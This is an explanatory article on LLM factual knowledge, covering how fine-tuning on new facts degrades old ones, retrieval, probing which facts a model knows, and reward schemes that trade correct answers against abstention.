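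Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) showed in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that training a model on facts it lacks can damage what it already knows. They fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on mixtures of facts it could already produce and facts it never produced in repeated sampling. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the familiar ones, and its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly as it learned them.

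In the most extreme case, the model was trained only on new facts. It still answered 95.6 percent of the questions it had originally known well when training stopped at the best point, but only 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, but mainly because the model had not yet learned most of the new facts.

Later work found a way to add facts with much less damage. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment, mainly with Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Accuracy on known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points as the model learned new ones, and didn't fall when they left the new facts out. They then added a penalty for moving away from an earlier snapshot of the model:

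$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{snapshot}} \,\|\, P_{\text{current}}\big)$$

The first term rewards learning the training answers. The second grows as the model's output probabilities drift from the snapshot's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This method, called self-distillation, cut the drop from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without it. Training only the attention layers also works if a developer wants to teach just a format or style. When trained this way, the model learned almost no new facts and kept nearly all its old ones.

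The damage comes largely from similarity between new and old names. Kaplan and colleagues taught the model countries for invented places such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of real names, and for random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the name-like places cost 39 points of accuracy on real ones, while the codes cost at most 4. A simplified model of memory explains why. If the vectors $k_{\text{new}}$ and $k_{\text{old}}$ represent the two places, one training step on the new fact changes the old place's score for country $y$ by

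$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\, u_{\text{new}} - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{new}}, k_{\text{old}}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $u_y$ is the readout vector for $y$, $u_{\text{new}}$ is the one for the new fact's answer, and $\bar u$ is the average readout vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the places are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, while a code with a very different vector has little effect. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

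Kaplan and colleagues note that the interference might disrupt recall of old facts without erasing them. If so, fine-tuning could teach the model missing facts while making it fail to recall others that it still stores.

### Supplying facts by search

Retrieval leaves the parameters alone. Software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested two models on four sets of questions with and without retrieved documents. Before any special training, the average results were:

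| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no documents | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with documents | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no documents | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with documents | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |

With retrieved documents, Qwen gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Llama gave more right answers but no fewer wrong ones, because it also declined to answer less often. Retrieved documents can be irrelevant or wrong, and a model may answer from them anyway. Some questions need facts from several documents, and on the hardest set of these, Llama got only 12.5 percent right even with retrieval.

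### Mapping what a model knows

A system that chooses between answering, thinking and searching needs to estimate whether the model knows the answer. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, estimated which facts five open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters know. They wrote questions in Arabic and English about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, many of them obscure, and sampled eight answers to each. A fact counts as known if at least 75 percent of the valid answers are right, weak if at least 25 percent are, and unknown otherwise.

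Between 67 and 93 percent of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. Models from different families overlapped more in their unknown facts than in their known ones. The number of facts in both models' sets, divided by the number in either, was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones.

Much of that contrast comes from the sizes of the sets. If two unrelated models each failed on a random 90 percent of facts, both would fail on 81 percent and at least one would fail on 99 percent, so the overlap in their unknown facts would be 0.82. The overlap in their known facts would be only 0.05. For the models in the study, the overlap was 5 to 12 times the chance level for known facts and 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown ones. The high overlap in unknown facts is still useful, because the facts one model doesn't know are a good first guess at the facts another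 doesn't know.

A single sample was usually enough to identify an unknown fact. When that answer was wrong, the full test also classified the fact as unknown 91 to 97 percent of the time. Separating weak facts from known ones took at least four samples. Sorting a training set therefore takes few samples, but someone has to check them against the correct answers. The study's simulated system also depends on the correct answers, because it responds only if a first sample was correct, which a real system couldn't check. On the Arabic questions, it cut Gemma 4 12B's wrong answers from 90.3 to 1.6 percent, while correct answers fell from 8.5 to 6.9 percent.

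Once trained, a probe on the hidden state before the answer doesn't need the correct answers. It separated known from unknown facts with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.95 in three models, but the test left out weak facts, which are probably the hardest to classify.

Thinking added little on these questions. Raising GPT-OSS 120B's effort setting from low to high increased its thinking from 73 to 1,420 tokens, but the share of known Arabic facts rose only from 11.5 to 16.1 percent. Two of the three models that could think wrote about twice as much on unknown facts as on known ones, and their answers about the unknown facts were nearly always wrong.

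Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the unknown facts are missing rather than just hard to extract, because 91 to 98 percent of them never appeared in eight samples. This is weak evidence, because Yang and colleagues recovered some answers after 128 failures. The map shows which short questions a model can answer. Finding out how many of the unknown facts are stored would also require having the models continue the original articles.

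### When the remedies conflict

Rewarding a model only for correct answers improves recall, but it also removes abstention, because declining earns nothing and a guess sometimes pays. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared several ways of training two models on Natural Questions:

| | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / declined / wrong | Qwen 2.5 7B: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
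| Before training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3% | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7% | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0% |
| Fixed scores of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5% | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7% | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2% |

Rewarding only correct answers raised Qwen's rate of right answers by 14 points and its rate of wrong answers by 18.5 points. Llama's rate of wrong answers fell, probably because it had few refusals to begin with that could turn into guesses.

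The third row uses the reward from *TruthRL*, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Training compares each answer with a group of others to the same question. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the refusals score above average, so training makes them more common. Early in training there are many such groups, and in one run the model ended up declining every question. This isn't inevitable, since *TruthRL* reports that on the same set of questions the method cut Llama's wrong answers from 49.2 to 30.9 percent and left its correct answers almost unchanged.

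KARL rewards declining only if no attempt in the group gave the right answer. If at least one did, declining is penalized as much as a wrong answer. In a first stage, KARL rewards only correct answers on half the training questions, so the model improves its recall before it learns to decline more. After training, both models gave more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones.

The trade-off remains, because both models gave fewer correct answers than with the correct-only reward. Which result is better depends on the cost of an error. If a right answer is worth 1 point and a wrong one costs $c$, the two methods are equally good for Llama when

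$$56.3 - 43.7c = 42.7 - 16.7c$$

which gives $c \approx 0.50$. For Qwen, the same calculation gives about 0.28. KARL is therefore the better choice for Llama whenever a wrong answer does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

Training to improve recall and training to teach abstention can also use the same examples in conflicting ways. Yang and colleagues found that the most useful questions for improving recall were those the model never answered correctly in 128 samples. These questions made up about 18 percent of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83 percent of the gain from training on all of it. Methods that teach abstention often label such questions "I don't know", which could teach a model to decline questions it might have learned to answer.

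Training recall first and abstention second reduces this problem, but the first stage can't reward only correct answers. When Gao and colleagues tried that, Llama stopped declining questions entirely. The second stage then had no refusals to reward, so the model still answered every question, 44.5 percent of them wrongly.
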